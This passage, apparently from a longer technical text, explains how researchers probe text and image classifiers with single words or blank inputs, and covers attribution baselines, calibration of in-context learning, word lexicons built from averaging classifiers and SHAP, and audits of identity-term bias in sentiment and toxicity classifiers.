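Guessing would score 50%. Averaging the scores of separate models, which is an additive method, improved on text alone by less than half a point. The best joint model gained more than six points, so interactions matter on this task, although the 2020 models still scored far below people.

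A one-word ranking would miss most of this, because the insult depends on the whole caption and the picture together. "Smell" is harmless next to a grey image. Repeating the probe with a picture of a skunk would not be enough either, because Kiela and colleagues give "skunks have a very particular smell" as a harmless caption for the same picture. Slurs are the words a probe would find most easily, but the researchers had removed memes containing them because a slur is hateful whatever the picture.

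An additive classifier could still label the skunk example correctly. If the caption and the skunk picture each add 1 to the score and the threshold for "hateful" is 1.5, only the combination counts as hateful. But the caption would then add 1 with every other picture too. A ranking might put the caption's words near the top of the hateful list even though they are harmless with almost any picture.

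Errors by trained models show both kinds of effect. *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) examines harmless memes that VisualBERT, another joint text-and-image network, wrongly labelled hateful. One was captioned "I ordered a dishwasher and they sent me a sandwich maker". "Dishwasher" contributed strongly to the error, and the network's attention weights linked it to the part of the picture showing a woman. In a meme about goat meat, "Islamic" contributed strongly without a notable link to any part of the picture. A one-word probe with a neutral image would probably detect the effect of "Islamic" but might miss that of "dishwasher". This reading is tentative because it rests on two examples, and attention weights do not establish that the woman caused the error.

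### Choosing a neutral picture

Methods that explain image classifiers also require choosing a filler. Integrated Gradients, one of the most widely used, gradually changes a filler image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The pixel scores sum to f(image) − f(filler), so they depend on the filler, as a baseline-corrected word score does.

The usual filler is a black image, which Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) still describe as standard practice in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. But *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for photographs of skin, because black is a strong sign of melanoma. If a classifier combined such photographs with doctors' notes, using a black filler could make every word look like evidence of cancer unless the researcher subtracted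 the class baseline.

Black images are also usually unlike anything in the training data, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, and random noise has the same drawback. Averaging over several noise images produces cleaner explanations, but each image is still an outlier.

A mean image can be just as unusual, though it may seem more representative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the mean of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, which few photographs resemble. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists other candidates, including a white image, the median of each pixel, and an input chosen to make the network as undecided as possible. This last input gives every category a similar class baseline, which makes raw scores easier to compare, but the filler can still interact with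 the words.

Kim, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of the filler on 500 ImageNet photographs in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). They gave higher scores to better explanations, judged by how the prediction changed when they inserted or deleted the pixels ranked as most important.

| Explanation method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy of the photograph |
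|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the filler nearly doubled the score of the standard method, and each method did best with a different filler. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes an earlier comparison that similarly found no best choice among black, noise, blurred and maximally different images. Blurring would not work for a one-word probe because it has no original photograph to blur.

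Kim and colleagues also compared logits with probabilities, and explanations based on logits scored worse in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. They attribute the difference to small or unstable gradients. A one-word probe doesn't use gradients, so the result may not count against sorting words by logit.

To avoid relying on a single artificial picture, the researcher can run each word with a sample of real images, say 500 from the dataset, and average the logits, as EMAP does for each text in its third step. The images are realistic, although some won't fit the word. This takes considerable computation, because 1,000 words with 500 images require 500,000 runs, but it lets the researcher report how much each word's score varies. A high score with every image is better evidence that a word drives the classifier than a high score with only a few.

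Averaging probabilities would be less satisfactory, because the ranking would partly reflect what people tend to photograph. In the example of U and V, the two words tie on A if the images that add (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally common. If the image that favours B is three times as common as the other, U averages 0.30 on A and V averages 0.38.

The developer can also train the classifier on some posts with a blank in place of the picture, so that the blank is no longer out-of-distribution. The developer should choose these posts at random, because if the blank appeared only in posts that had no picture, and those posts were sadder than the rest, the classifier could learn that a blank indicates sadness. Hu and Flaxman dropped every post without a picture, so their classifier could not learn what a missing picture indicates.

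### Blank text is not always neutral

The same problem arises when the filler is text. A language model can classify a text if the user places it after a prompt containing a few labelled examples and compares the probabilities of the label words as the next word. The prompt is then part of the filler, and its wording can affect the scores. Prompt wording also affects the scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers.

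In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, one negative and one positive film review as examples, then had it classify the text "N/A". An unbiased classifier would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

The researchers traced such preferences to three sources. GPT-3 tended to repeat labels frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in the model's training data. In a test with fourteen equally common topics, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

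Their correction divides by the class baseline. If pᵢ is the probability of label i for the real text and bᵢ is its probability for the content-free text, the corrected score is

sᵢ = pᵢ / bᵢ

and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. A review with a 60% probability of Positive gets 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for Positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for Negative, so the answer changes to Negative. Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting bᵢ instead of dividing by it, which worked better for generating text but worse for classification.

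Dividing probabilities is equivalent to subtracting logits, up to a constant shared by all categories. The correction therefore subtracts the baseline as a one-word probe does, but for all categories at once. It also solves the problem of U and V. When the text contributes nothing, the image that adds (0, 1, 0) gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Dividing each word's probabilities by these and rescaling them to sum to one returns the probability of A to 0.47 for both words. The effect of any additive image cancels out, provided the researcher measures the baseline with the same image.

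The gains in accuracy were often large. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic without any examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On film reviews with four examples, a smaller GPT-3 model improved from 59.1% to 79.9%, while the largest improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%, since it had few errors left to correct.

### Different blanks give different baselines

The correction depends on which text stands for "no content". Zhao and colleagues compared several, with the following accuracies.

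| Content-free text | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5% | 48.5% |
| "the" | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| Empty text | 72.9% | 64.7% |
| "N/A" | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| "abc" | 77.5% | 57.3% |
| Average of "N/A", a mask symbol and empty text | 79.0% | 66.5% |
| "the man." | 79.4% | 62.0% |

Every blank was better than no correction, but the blanks differed by up to ten points. The blank "abc" was among the better choices for reviews but the worst for news. Averaging three blanks did well on both.

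Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that "N/A" itself leans towards Positive in sentiment tasks, and that even one random English word worked better as a blank text. A larger problem appeared in a dataset of tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". The language model GPT-J favoured neither label when given random English words. When the words were drawn at random from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the two labels were about equally common in the data. The tweets' usual vocabulary alone was enough to push the model towards "hate".

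Fei and colleagues estimate the baseline from 20 texts of average length, made of random words from the dataset, and divide each label's probability by its average over those texts. On three collections of tweets, with eight examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average F1 from 50.8 to 64.2, while correcting with "N/A" lowered it to 48.4. Without examples, the "N/A" correction lowered F1 from 56.0 to 30.9.

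The baseline determines what a word's positive score means. Suppose the classifier gives "hate" a probability of 0.8 when the input is a single word. That word points towards hate if the baseline is 0.5, from random English, but away from it if the baseline is 0.95, from the tweets' own vocabulary. Because there are only two labels, changing the baseline doesn't change the order of the words, but it does change the cut-off for a list of "words that indicate hate".

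The length of the neutral text also matters. Fei and colleagues found that random texts gave better corrections when they were similar in length to the input. A single word's score should therefore be compared with the scores of other single words, for instance by subtracting the average score of all the words tested. The 0.95 baseline came from longer strings and may be too high for single words.

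### Label bias in more recent models

Label bias also appears in models newer than GPT-3. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama-2 models with at most two examples in the prompt and found that, on most tasks, they did well on some categories and consistently failed on others. Models with additional training to follow instructions were also biased, but less so.

The correction can make results worse when labels are longer than one token. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eight datasets with labels such as "card delivery estimate". A model computes the probability of such a label by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which gives long labels very small baselines. Dividing by such a small baseline can give a label the highest score regardless of the text. With Llama 3.1, the standard correction cut average F1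 from 54.2 to 15.4. Taking the nth root of the probability of an n-token label before dividing raised average F1 to 63.5.

Even the improved correction lowered F1 on two datasets with only four or five simple labels, from 83.8 to 78.0 and from 42.3 to 38.2. In both cases, the examples in the prompt already covered every label, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense concluded that the correction was unnecessary.

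Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, instead estimate the bias from real texts, using the model's outputs on a batch of the texts it has to classify. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, compared this approach with content-free text in severe cases, where a model gave almost every text the same label. They tested five models with 20 pairs of label words, some of them arbitrary, such as "fast" and "slow" in place of "positive" and "negative". When the labels were "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions. About three quarters of such collapses were towards the label the model already favoured before it had any examples.

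Guo and Yuan found that 45 of 86 conditions with eight examples in the prompt collapsed. Correcting with content-free text repaired 16 of them. Subtracting the batch average restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. The model's response to a blank is therefore often a poor estimate of its bias on real texts, and a word's score relative to an empty input may have the wrong sign.

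In the 36 repaired conditions, the models had still been giving different scores to texts with different labels, but a constant shift had put nearly every score on the same side of the threshold. Such a shift doesn't change a ranking by log-odds (the difference between the two labels' logits), so a model that gives every text the same label can still rank texts usefully. In the other nine conditions, the scores contained no useful information about the texts even after the shift, so ranking texts by them would be meaningless.

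## Word lists from models that add up or average words

Some classifiers average the vectors of a text's words and compute each category's logit as a linear function of that average, so a list of one-word scores shows exactly how they score whole documents. These classifiers ignore word order, but they are fast and, on some tasks, nearly as accurate as much more complicated models.

### How one-word scores determine a document's score

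Suppose a text has N words with the vectors x₁, …, x_N. An averaging classifier's logit for one category is

z(text) = w · (x₁ + … + x_N)/N + b

where w is a list of weights, b is the bias, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. If the text consists of word i alone, the average is just xᵢ, so the one-word score is

sᵢ = w · xᵢ + b

Averaging the one-word scores of all the words in the text gives

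(s₁ + … + s_N)/N = w · (x₁ + … + x_N)/N + b = z(text)

The document's logit is therefore the average of its words' one-word logits, with a word that occurs twice counted twice. The full list of one-word logits is enough to work out the classifier's prediction for any text without running it. One-word probabilities can't be used this way, because the softmax is not linear and their average is not generally the document's probability.

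Zolotov and Kung (2017) prove an equivalent result in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*. The fastText classifier averages the word vectors, then multiplies the average by a matrix to get the logits. Zolotov and Kung multiply each word's vector by the matrix first, which gives each word one number per category, and then average these numbers. For any given document, both methods produce the same probabilities.

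They also prove that subtracting a constant from all of a word's numbers doesn't change any document's probabilities, even if the constant differs from word to word. Two classifiers can therefore behave identically on every text but rank words differently by raw logit, which is another reason to subtract each word's average over the categories before ranking.

The proof doesn't cover some optional fastText features, including vectors for sequences of neighbouring words. With these vectors, "not good" has its own vector, so a list of single words no longer accounts for the whole score.

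Even in a linear averaging classifier, a word's one-word score differs from the effect of removing it, because removal also changes the number of words in the average. In this example, the bias is 0 and the text "great slow film" has a logit of 1.

| Word | One-word score | Logit after deleting the word | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| slow | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| film | 1 | 1 | 0 |

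"Film" raises the score of an empty text, but removing it from this text doesn't change the score, because its score equals the average of the other two words' scores. In a text of N words, the removal effect is the word's score minus the text's average, divided by N − 1. Both measures therefore rank the words in a text in the same order, although the signs can differ.

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, reports results similar to those of the neural networks of its time on several tasks. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) found a larger gap in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*. Their linear averaging classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 88.1% for the best network that used word order. On whole reviews, the figures were 89.0%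 and 92.6%.

### What hidden layers change

Iyyer and colleagues wanted to see how much of that gap they could close without using word order. They passed the average vector through several hidden layers before computing the logits. Each hidden layer applies a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero.

A network with a single hidden unit shows that this breaks the derivation. Suppose "great" alone gives the unit an input of 4, "slow" alone gives it −2, and the score is the unit's output after ReLU. The one-word scores are 4 and 0, with an average of 2. In the text "great slow", the average input is 1, so the score is 1. A neutral word with an input of 0 in place of "slow" would have given a score of 2, so "slow" lowers the text's score even though its one-word score is the same as a neutral word's.

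Single words are also unusual inputs for such a network. The average vectors of long texts lie close together because the texts consist mostly of the same common words. Iyyer and colleagues point out that replacing "loved" with "despised" in a sentence about a film barely changes the average. The vectors for the two words alone are much further apart, so a network trained on averages may have to extrapolate when it is given a single word. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, which applies the same weights to every input.

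Adding hidden layers raised accuracy on film-review sentences from 83.6% to 86.3%. Iyyer and colleagues replaced "awesome" in "the film's performances were awesome" with "cool", "okay", "underwhelming" and "the worst", and measured how much each layer's output changed. The linear classifier did not meaningfully distinguish between the replacements, while the deeper layers increasingly separated the negative sentences from the original.

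One-word scores still helped to explain this network's mistakes. Iyyer and colleagues fed it the words of several sentences one at a time and found that "not" and "n't" strongly predicted a negative label. Averaging in a strongly negative "not" gives the right label for "this movie was not good" but the wrong one for "the movie was not bad", and the network labelled both negative. It also leaned negative on 92 real sentences that contained a negation and the word "but", labelling 60.9% of them negative although 48 of the 92 were positive. Short inputs may have been less of a problem here than usual because most of the networks in the study were trained on labelled phrases as well as whole sentences.

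### An empathy lexicon from single words

In *Learning Word Ratings for Empathy and Distress from Document-Level User Responses*, Sedoc, Buechel and colleagues (2019) used one-word inputs to build a dictionary meant to rate every word for empathy (feeling for someone) and distress (suffering with someone). Such a list is difficult to write by hand because no clear set of words separates the two, and words like "warm" and "tender" often have nothing to do with either.

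In an earlier study, people read news stories, wrote a message in response, and rated their own empathy and distress from 1 to 7. Sedoc and colleagues trained a network with two hidden ReLU layers to predict these ratings from the average of the message's word vectors. They then gave the trained network one word's vector at a time and took its output as that word's rating.

They compared this with three simpler methods that do not use word vectors.

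- Mean star rating averages the ratings of all the documents that contain the word.
- Mean binary rating does the same after reducing each document's rating to 0 or 1, depending on whether it is below or above the median.
- Regression weights come from a linear model that predicts a document's rating from the relative frequency of each word.

There were no human ratings of words for empathy, so the researchers first tested the methods on valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control). They trained on about 10,000 sentences that people had rated for these qualities, and compared the resulting word scores with human ratings of 13,915 words. They then made an empathy lexicon with each method and used it to predict the empathy of 2,405 Facebook users who had filled in empathy questionnaires. Each user's predicted empathy was the average score of the words in their posts. The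 table gives the correlations with the human ratings and the questionnaires.

| Method | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Facebook users' empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one-word inputs | .64 | .45 | .50 | .18 |
| Mean star rating | .39 | .22 | .14 | .09 |
| Regression weights | .36 | .22 | .13 | .09 |
| Mean binary rating | .31 | .18 | .11 | .07 |

The network did best throughout. Its scores correlate at .64 with the human ratings of valence, so the two share about 41% of their variation. On Facebook, the share is only about 3%, but that task was harder because it required inferring a lasting trait from a lexicon of momentary reactions.

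The network probably does better because of its word vectors, which come from 600 billion tokens of text. The simple methods give unreliable scores to words that occur only once in the rated texts, whereas the network can use what it has learned about words with similar vectors. Such vectors already contain much information about sentiment. Iyyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of 3,000 positive and negative words, and it classified 1,000 new words with over 95% accuracy.

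The comparison does not show how much the hidden layers contributed, because none of the simple methods used the word vectors. A linear model of the averaged vectors would have shown this. If it had matched the network, Sedoc and colleagues could have had equally good word ratings from a model whose score for a document is exactly the average of its scores for the words.

### Odd words at the top

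The final lexicon contains ratings for 9,356 words, all from the messages about news stories. The three words with the highest empathy ratings are "lukemia" (a misspelling), "lakota" and "healing". The lowest are "joke", "worrying" and "wacky". For distress, "inhumane", "dehumanizes" and "mistreating" rate highest, and "dunno", "guessing" and the misspelling "somehwere" are among the lowest.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that names rank highly because readers expressing sympathy named the people and places in the news stories, which described suffering. Grouping words by meaning and rating produced one high-empathy cluster that included Detroit, Chicago and Atlanta, and another of mostly surnames. Names, dates, numbers and punctuation make up roughly 6% of the lexicon. These are shortcut words, and a different set of news stories would presumably have put other places near the top.

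The researchers consider such entries useful for prediction but less so for psychology. But they could be among the most valuable entries for someone studying the network, since a high rating for "Detroit" might mean the network rates messages about that city as more empathic. To confirm this, one would replace the city's name in real messages and record how the predicted rating changes.

### Agreement with people is a test of the lexicon

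A correlation with human word ratings shows that a lexicon rates words much as people do, but not that its scores explain the network's predictions for documents. The regression model predicts a document's rating as the exact average of its words' scores, so its weights explain its predictions faithfully, yet they correlate with human valence ratings at only .36. The network's one-word scores correlate at .64, but because the network has hidden layers, they need not add up to its document ratings.

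A simple test of their faithfulness would be to average each document's one-word scores and compare the result with the network's prediction. Sedoc and colleagues do not report this comparison. They considered using the lexicons to predict people's ratings of documents, but found too few examples to tell the methods apart. That test too would have measured agreement with people rather than with the network.

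Human ratings vary as well. *Augmenting semantic lexicons using word embeddings and transfer learning* (2021) describes a dataset in which 50 people rated the happiness of each word. The ratings for a word had an average standard deviation of 1.38, but the standard error of the mean is only about 0.2 (1.38/√50). Disagreement between raters therefore limits a lexicon's match to any one person's ratings more than its match to the average rating.

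A lexicon that doesn't come from a document classifier can also agree with human judgments. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) is a practical guide to using large language models alongside human raters.

### Shapley values

In a footnote, Sedoc and colleagues make the stronger claim that their method is mathematically equivalent to SHAP, a well-known way of explaining individual predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

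To find a word's Shapley value, start with an empty text, add the words one at a time, and note how much the score changes when the word in question arrives. Repeat this for every possible order of adding the words, and average the changes. The words keep their positions in the text, and only the order of adding them varies. With n words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

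where S runs over all sets of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

For "not good", whose inclusion and removal effects had opposite signs for "good", there are two orders.

| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" first | +2 | −3.5 |
| "not" first | −1 | −0.5 |
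| Average (Shapley value) | +0.5 | −2 |

The two Shapley values add up to −1.5, the score of "not good" minus the score of the empty text. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) gives this property for texts of any length. The interaction of −3 is split equally between the words, so each word's Shapley value is 1.5 lower than its one-word score.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties. The values must add up to the model's output, absent features must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the values are unique only once the researcher has fixed a rule for scoring a text with some of its words absent, because different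 rules give different Shapley values.

### When a one-word score is a Shapley value

The claim of equivalence holds for a text of one word. There is only one order in which to add words, so the word's Shapley value is its score minus the baseline. For longer texts, whether the claim holds depends on the model and on how absent words are treated.

Take the linear averaging classifier again, and replace absent words with vectors of zeros while keeping N the same. Adding word i then always changes the score by

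w · xᵢ / N = (sᵢ − b)/N

regardless of which words are already there. This is also the word's Shapley value. It equals the baseline-corrected one-word score divided by the length of the text, so the two measures agree up to scale. Zeros are a natural choice for Sedoc and colleagues' network, because it already gives unknown words a vector of zeros and counts them in the length.

Deleting absent words altogether gives different values because each remaining word has more weight in the average. The results for "great slow film" are as follows.

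| Word | One-word score | Shapley value with zeros | Shapley value with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| slow | −1 | −0.33 | −1.17 |
| film | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both sets of Shapley values add up to the text's logit of 1 and rank the words in the same order, but the values computed with deletion are not proportional to the one-word scores.

SHAP averages the model's output over the values that absent features might have had. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the feature and its average in the data. In an averaging classifier, this compares each word with the average word, so a mildly positive word gets a negative SHAP value if the average word is more positive.

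With hidden layers, the claim fails even with the choice of zeros. In the example with one hidden unit, "great" has a one-word score of 4 and a Shapley value of 1.5, while "slow" has a one-word score of 0 and a Shapley value of −0.5. Rescaling the one-word scores cannot make them match the Shapley values, because a score of 0 stays 0 at any scale. Lundberg and Lee note that the order of adding features matters when a model is nonlinear, so they average over all orders.

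The network that Sedoc and colleagues used has two layers of this kind, so the footnote's claim about it does not hold in general. The two measures could still be close if the network is nearly linear over its usual inputs. Calculating both for a few hundred messages would show how close they are.

### Reading the weights of a linear classifier

If a linear classifier has a separate weight for each word, a researcher can read the weights without probing the model. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) did this in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*. They wanted to help outreach workers find posts that might precede violence, so they collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from 173 young people in Chicago who had suggested on Twitter that they were linked to gangs. Social work students and people from the affected neighbourhoods marked each tweet for aggression,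 loss and substance use.

Each theme had its own linear classifier, which used single words, pairs of words, grammatical categories and scores from a dictionary of emotional language. The table gives the features with the largest weights, the average precision (how well the classifier ranks relevant tweets above others) and the result of random guessing.

| Theme | Top five features | Average precision | Random guessing |
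|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | free, miss, bro, love, you | .51 | .20 |
| Substance use | smoke, cup, drank, a mention of another user, purple | .24 | .20 |
| Aggression | middle finger emoji, syringe emoji, opps, pipe, 2017 | .31 | .26 |

The word "free" is at the top of the list for loss. Blandfort and colleagues, who define loss to include the imprisonment of a friend or relative, explain that these users often wish for someone to be freed from prison. "Free" is therefore a good predictor of loss, but an outsider judging the list by plausibility alone might take it for an error.

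"2017" is harder to defend as a top feature for aggression, because the researchers downloaded the tweets in February 2017 and the year may just mark recent posts. The weights describe the classifier exactly, but this classifier ranks aggressive tweets only slightly better than chance, so its top features are weak evidence about how aggression appears in tweets. Annotators also disagreed more about aggression than about the other themes. Of the 457 tweets that at least one annotator marked as aggressive, a majority marked only 185. Pictures were more informative than text for this theme, with an average precision of up to .55, but a word list leaves them out.

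Even in a linear classifier, a word's weight can differ from its one-word score. The one-word text "free" would activate the feature for the word, the feature for the word with its grammatical category, and the features for its emotion dictionary scores. Its one-word score would be the sum of all these contributions.

Blandfort and colleagues also warn about features that occur together. If two features always appear in the same tweets, a classifier can rely on either one and ignore the other. The feature it relies on would then have a large weight even though the classifier could do without it, and the other would look irrelevant even though it carries the same information.

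### Lexicons from transformers

Most current text classifiers are transformers, in which the vector for each word depends on the other words in the text, so their scores for one-word inputs have no exact relation to their scores for documents. In *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a study of sentiment, a word's SHAP value in a linear classifier was its weight times its frequency-based value in the text, but computing SHAP values for a transformer required masking parts of each sentence and running the model again.

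Rizinski, Peshov and colleagues (2023) built a lexicon from such values in *Sentiment Analysis in Finance*. They trained the transformer RoBERTa to label financial headlines and news sentences as positive or negative, then calculated the SHAP values of the words in thousands of other sentences. They added up each word's positive and negative values separately and assigned the word the sentiment with the larger total.

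| Word | Positive uses | Average positive value | Negative uses | Average negative value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 426 | .091 | 151 | .021 | positive |
| china | 213 | .042 | 213 | .033 | positive |
| million | 117 | .050 | 168 | .049 | negative |

"China" pushed the prediction up exactly as often as it pushed it down. "Million" is labelled negative because its negative uses were more frequent, although its positive uses had a slightly stronger effect on average. A one-word probe would give each of these words a single score and hide the variation in its effect. The lexicon also contains apparent artefacts. "Amp", probably a remnant of the code for "&" on web pages, was one of the most frequent entries and got a negative label.

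Rizinski and colleagues classify a sentence by adding up the scores of its words. Their lexicon averaged 72.7% accuracy over 22 combinations of source text, settings and test set, compared with 29.6% for the Loughran-McDonald lexicon, a standard list that experts compiled by hand. Most of the gap arose because the expert list could not classify about 60% of the sentences, which the researchers counted as errors. On the sentences it could classify, its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 74.4% for the new lexicon. Combining the two lexicons raised this accuracy to 79.3%.

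The test sets also contained far more positive sentences than negative ones. The combined lexicon achieved the best accuracy, 84.3%, on a set of 885 sentences. Since 774 of those were positive, always answering "positive" would have scored 87.5%. The lexicon was still somewhat useful, because it correctly identified 72% of the negative sentences, but its accuracy alone is weak evidence of how good the word scores are.

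The lexicon classified sentences about 87 times faster than RoBERTa on a CPU. Building it required calculating SHAP values for 9,202 sentences, which took about 23 hours on a GPU. Scoring each of its 5,751 words alone would have taken only one run of the transformer per word. Comparing those scores with the lexicon's would show which words the transformer treats differently in real sentences than on their own.

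## Identity words in toxicity and sentiment classifiers

A classifier can give a text a worse score because of a word that expresses no opinion, such as a person's name. An easy way to check for such unwanted associations is to feed the classifier the word alone or in a very short sentence, as auditors have done since at least 2017.

### Names and cuisines in a sentiment classifier

In July 2017, Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from popular, freely available components and found that it rated people's names differently by ethnicity. Speer describes the experiment in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a tutorial with five main steps.

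1. Download GloVe vectors for about 1.9 million words, learned from a large collection of web pages.
2. Look up the vectors of the words in a published list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a logistic regression on 90% of these words to predict from a word's vector whether the word is positive or negative.
4. Score any other word by its log-odds of being positive rather than negative.
5. Score a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

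The classifier was right about 95% of the listed words it had not trained on. Speer then tried it on neutral sentences.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

A sentence's score is the average of its words' scores. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua in the table differ in one word out of four, so the names' own scores differ by 4 × (2.23 + 0.47) = 10.8. This is about half the gap between "low-cost" (9.2) and "totalitarian" (−10.9).

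In a 50-word text, swapping one name for the other would change the score by only about 0.2. Longer texts dilute the effect, but averaging over hundreds of reviews doesn't remove it, because random errors cancel out while a constant penalty for "Mexican" remains. Speer had noticed this in an earlier experiment with restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower sentiment scores for no good reason.

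To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 names on their own, in four groups: typically white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim names. Speer then computed the F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, so a lower value means less ethnic bias. Speer repeated the test with two other sets of word vectors.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic |
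|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, trained on Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Numberbatch is Speer's own project, and its training includes a step that removes some ethnic and gender associations. Numberbatch reduced the differences between groups but did not eliminate them. Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness here, although Numberbatch also draws on a database of facts about words, which may explain the better accuracy. Even with GloVe, group membership explained only about 21% of the variation in the names' scores. "Hank" scored 0.39 and "Mohammed" 0.83, so comparing two hand-picked names could have suggested the opposite bias.

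Speer's ConceptNet post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017) answers readers who objected that nobody builds serious classifiers this way. It discusses Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to names such as "DeShawn", which affects people with those names whatever the cause. According to the post, the developers blamed the system's handling of words missing from its vocabulary, which happened to include all the typical names of white Americans. Testing "DeShawn" alone cannot rule out this explanation, but testing invented words would help, because they should score about as high if it is correct.

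### Why a neutral word can score as toxic

Jigsaw's own researchers traced a similar problem to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They studied neural networks trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

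The researchers counted how often 51 identity terms occurred in toxic comments and in all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic, which makes it possible to estimate what share of the comments containing each word were toxic:

P(toxic, given the word) = P(word, given toxic) × P(toxic) / P(word)

For "gay", this is 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for several words. The estimates are rough because the published frequencies are rounded.

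| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A classifier that raises its score whenever "gay" occurs will therefore make fewer mistakes on the training data. It could do better still by learning which uses are abusive, but Dixon and colleagues point out that this requires enough harmless examples. Other words in a long comment may outweigh the effect of "gay", but a one-word text has no other words.

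Toxic comments also tend to be short, so a classifier may give any one-word text a raised score. This is another reason to compare single words only with each other.

The right score for a one-word text can also be unclear. Someone who replies to a comment with just "gay" may well mean it as an insult, so a high toxicity score is not obviously wrong. "I am gay" is much less ambiguous, which is a good reason to test words in short sentences.

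### Template sentences and added training data

Dixon and colleagues wrote templates with a gap for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a <IDENTITY> person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all <IDENTITY>"). Filling the gaps produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, a fair classifier should make the same errors for each.

To summarise the differences, the researchers compared each term's false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) with the overall rate, and added up the gaps:

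False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They calculated the same sum for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

They then tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the worst-affected terms. They assumed that published articles were harmless, and when they checked 1,000 samples, 99.5% were. For each term, they added enough passages of each length to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the normal level for that length. For a control model, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They trained each version ten times.

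| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Balanced passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
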